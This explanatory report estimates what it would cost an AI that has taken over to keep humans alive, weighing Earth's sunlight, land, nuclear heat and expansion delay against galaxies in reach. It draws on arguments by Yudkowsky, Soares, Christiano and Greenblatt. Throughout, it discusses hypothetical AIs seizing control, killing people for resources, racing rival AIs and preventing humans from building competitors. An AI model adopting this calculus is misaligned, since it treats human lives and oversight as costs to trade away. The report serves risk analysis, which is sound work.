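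Gains from trade don't guarantee that people could pay for the sunlight they use. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, a country that makes both hot dogs and buns faster than its neighbour still saves an hour of work in 26 by trading with it. But he points out that the rule assumes both parties continue to exist. A person's work could still be worth less than the land and energy that keep the person alive, just as horses were replaced by cars when their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

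Given the areas above, each person would have to do work that the AI valued more than 200 kilowatts of electricity to outbid solar panels for their share of today's farmland. If their food were grown in sunlit greenhouses, the threshold would be about 3 kilowatts. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so even an AI that needed a hundred times that power, or 2 kilowatts, to think equally well would have no economic reason to keep people.

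Leaving a gap would also take some engineering. Collectors inside Earth's orbit would circle the Sun faster than Earth does, so the gap wouldn't naturally stay in line with the planet. Waste heat is a bigger problem. In the long run, the collectors must give off all the energy they absorb as heat, unless the agent stores it or beams it away. If they radiated evenly from inside Earth's orbit, Earth would receive about as much infrared as it now gets in sunlight. Together with the sunlight through the gap, that would warm Earth by over 60°C before feedbacks. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies mentions this danger and concludes that preserving Earth is probably possible but would take some resources.

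The same heat balance complicates Soares's claim that Earth would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun. If the enclosure had no gap and radiated its waste heat evenly in all directions, Earth would be dark but not especially cold. It would freeze only if the AI directed the heat elsewhere or took the Sun apart. Crops would die whether or not Earth froze.

Yudkowsky also gives a much lower figure, which covers only the energy human bodies use. People run on 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone. Growing their food under lamps would take about 62 terawatts, some 75 times as much. Even that would be less than a five-trillionth of the Sun's output, and leaving Earth its sunlight would take almost 3,000 times as much.

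### The price of a month

An agent that aims to spread beyond the solar system could lose more resources through delay than by forgoing any of this. Christiano, replying to Soares, guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought the main loss from sparing them would come from the delay needed to keep Earth livable, which he put closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt similarly thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and that AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

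Neither of them shows a calculation, but their figures are easy to check. The expansion of the universe limits how far anything leaving Earth today can ever get, even at the speed of light. Cosmologists put the limit at about 16.5 billion light-years, measured by present distances, and it shrinks by one light-year for every year of waiting. The volume within reach depends on the cube of the distance, so the share lost each year is

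3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on what people might keep after an AI takeover, counts about 4 billion galaxies within reach. A year's delay would therefore lose 0.7 of a galaxy on average. A month's delay would lose 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total, well inside Christiano's range, whose ends correspond to delays of two days and five and a half years. Stars also waste fuel while the agent waits. The Sun lasts about 10 billion years, so it uses roughly a ten-billionth of its fuel each year, similar to the fraction of galaxies lost in a year's delay.

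The "under a month" estimate is a judgement that assumes extremely fast industry. If heat limits forced an agent to hold back its industry on Earth while it built the same capacity in space, it might lose one or two doublings. Those would take about a month if industry doubled every 16 days, as in Binder's fastest design, but one or two years if it doubled yearly, as Davidson and Hadshar expect. The conclusion doesn't depend on such fast industry, because the loss from even a two-year delay would be less than half a billionth.

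Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, while a year's delay loses 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of everything in 4 billion galaxies, so the two fractions can't be compared directly. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, Earth's sunlight is about 10⁻³⁰ of the total starlight within reach. An agent thinking on that scale would care far more about the lost time than about the sunlight.

### From one planet to many galaxies

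Before an agent can reach other galaxies, it must pass through stages in which Earth provides nearly all its resources. The table shows how much of the resources it could have it would give up by sparing people in each of two ways.

| What the agent can reach | Keeping today's habitat | Keeping people in shelters |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power on Earth's land | 32% of the land | About 1% of the land |
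| Nuclear power on Earth | Over 99% of the possible power for some years | Under 0.01% |
| The Sun's whole output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 4 billion galaxies | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for each month of delay | The same for each month, but probably fewer months |

The nuclear row needs explaining. Keeping warming below about 6°C would limit reactors to around 4,000 terawatts of heat. An agent with no such limit could use the sea as a heat sink, as the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggests. Warming all seawater from its average of about 4°C to 100°C would absorb

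1.4 × 10²¹ kg × 4,000 J/kg per °C × 96°C ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁶ J

which is enough to take in a million terawatts for 17 years. Compared with that, a habitable Earth leaves the agent only 0.4% of the power. Nobody has the fusion reactors to do this, but an agent that did would find the human habitat extremely expensive to keep.

Matter also becomes less scarce as the agent spreads, though more slowly than energy does. Earth contains about 0.2% of the mass of the Sun's planets, but about half the mass of the four rocky ones. An agent that wanted metal and rock near the Sun would give up a large share by leaving Earth intact, unless it could mine the giant planets or the Sun.

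Greenblatt ranks the options by how much of the agent's resources they would take. Preserving Earth's environment would take the most, followed by keeping people alive in shelters, then storing them as digital copies of their brains. He guesses that the copies might take around a trillionth of the agent's resources. The ranking is his judgement, but this report's calculations for land and power support it at every stage they cover. He may be too optimistic about time, since the shelters must be ready before the habitat fails, and building them would take up factories that the agent would otherwise use for its own growth.

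An agent that spares people would give up the largest share of resources early, when it may also be weakest and most hurried. Any concern it has for people would have to survive giving up a third of the land or most of the possible power, unless it can see that the loss is temporary. A patient agent would see the early sacrifice only as a delay, and would weigh a month against billions of years.

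### Rivals and impatience

An agent in a race can't do that. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every year. If one pauses for a month to protect the human habitat, it falls 6% behind. If the industries double every 16 days, the same pause leaves it with 27% of its rival's capacity, and it could easily lose a war.

Christiano therefore considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. Soares expects no long struggle over resources because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, sparing people would still take very few resources, although he thinks the winner wouldn't care. One reader of his post pointed out that several AIs might instead agree to divide everything among themselves and leave humanity out of the deal.

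People could themselves be an AI's rivals, since they could build another superintelligence. Soares argues that killing everyone is easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. Another reader replied that several AI guards for each person would take few resources compared with what people's bodies use. Two guards per person, at an assumed kilowatt each, would need about 17 terawatts. That is nearly all of today's energy supply but less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output, so the burden depends on how much energy the AI controls by then. Christiano likewise thinks that killing to win a conflict makes more sense for a weak AI than for a very powerful one.

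Impatience changes the result even more easily. Greenblatt says that slight concern may not be enough if a month's delay would lose the AI much more than a millionth of what it values. An AI that valued each year only 0.0012% less than the one before would lose a millionth from a month's delay. At 1% a year, which many economists would consider modest, it would lose 0.08%, or about 50 million times the loss in galaxies. Very impatient AIs would also have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people, Greenblatt notes, but this would help only before a takeover.

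### How much concern would be enough

Christiano uses people's own spending to show how little concern would be enough. A trillionth of human resources is about $100 a year for the whole world, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature and on many causes that hardly affect them. He thinks AIs could easily pick up a similar concern from their training or from dealing with the civilisation that made them.

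In the discussion of Redwood Research's post, a reader of Greenblatt's notes challenged the inference that an AI with slight concern for humans would give them a small share of its resources. The reader argued that one galaxy out of a billion is still a whole galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars, and that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, and he accepts that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter wouldn't have that concern.

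Another reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use, and concludes that it would slow its expansion to spare people. Killing everyone would lose it 8.3 billion points, the value of 8.3 million stars. But of the 4 × 10²⁰ stars in reach, about that many become unreachable every hour. The AI would therefore accept an hour's delay to save everyone, but not a month's, so whether it let people live would depend on whether it could protect them with very little delay. It would give up Earth's sunlight for good, which is worth less than a billionth of one star, and it would house people in shelters if that hardly slowed it down.

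Even an AI with enough concern might fail to act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities that take few resources and have little to do with their main work. An AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, but he doesn't take it for granted. An AI might also protect people in a way they wouldn't want. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but expects it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping actual humans.

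Greenblatt turns these considerations into rough probabilities. He thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs which have taken over would have some small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motivation would not be enough:

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

He rounds this to 70%. After allowing for AIs with stronger concern and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people and a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people, he expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction. Christiano estimated around a 50% chance of billions of deaths after a takeover.

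Others who accept similar estimates of the resources needed reach very different probabilities. The reader who proposed the points example thought the chance of even slight concern was at most 10–15%. Putting 12.5% into Greenblatt's formula gives 10% instead of 68%. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone and consumes Earth for resources. These probabilities are all judgements about what AIs would want, so measuring mass, land or power can't settle them.
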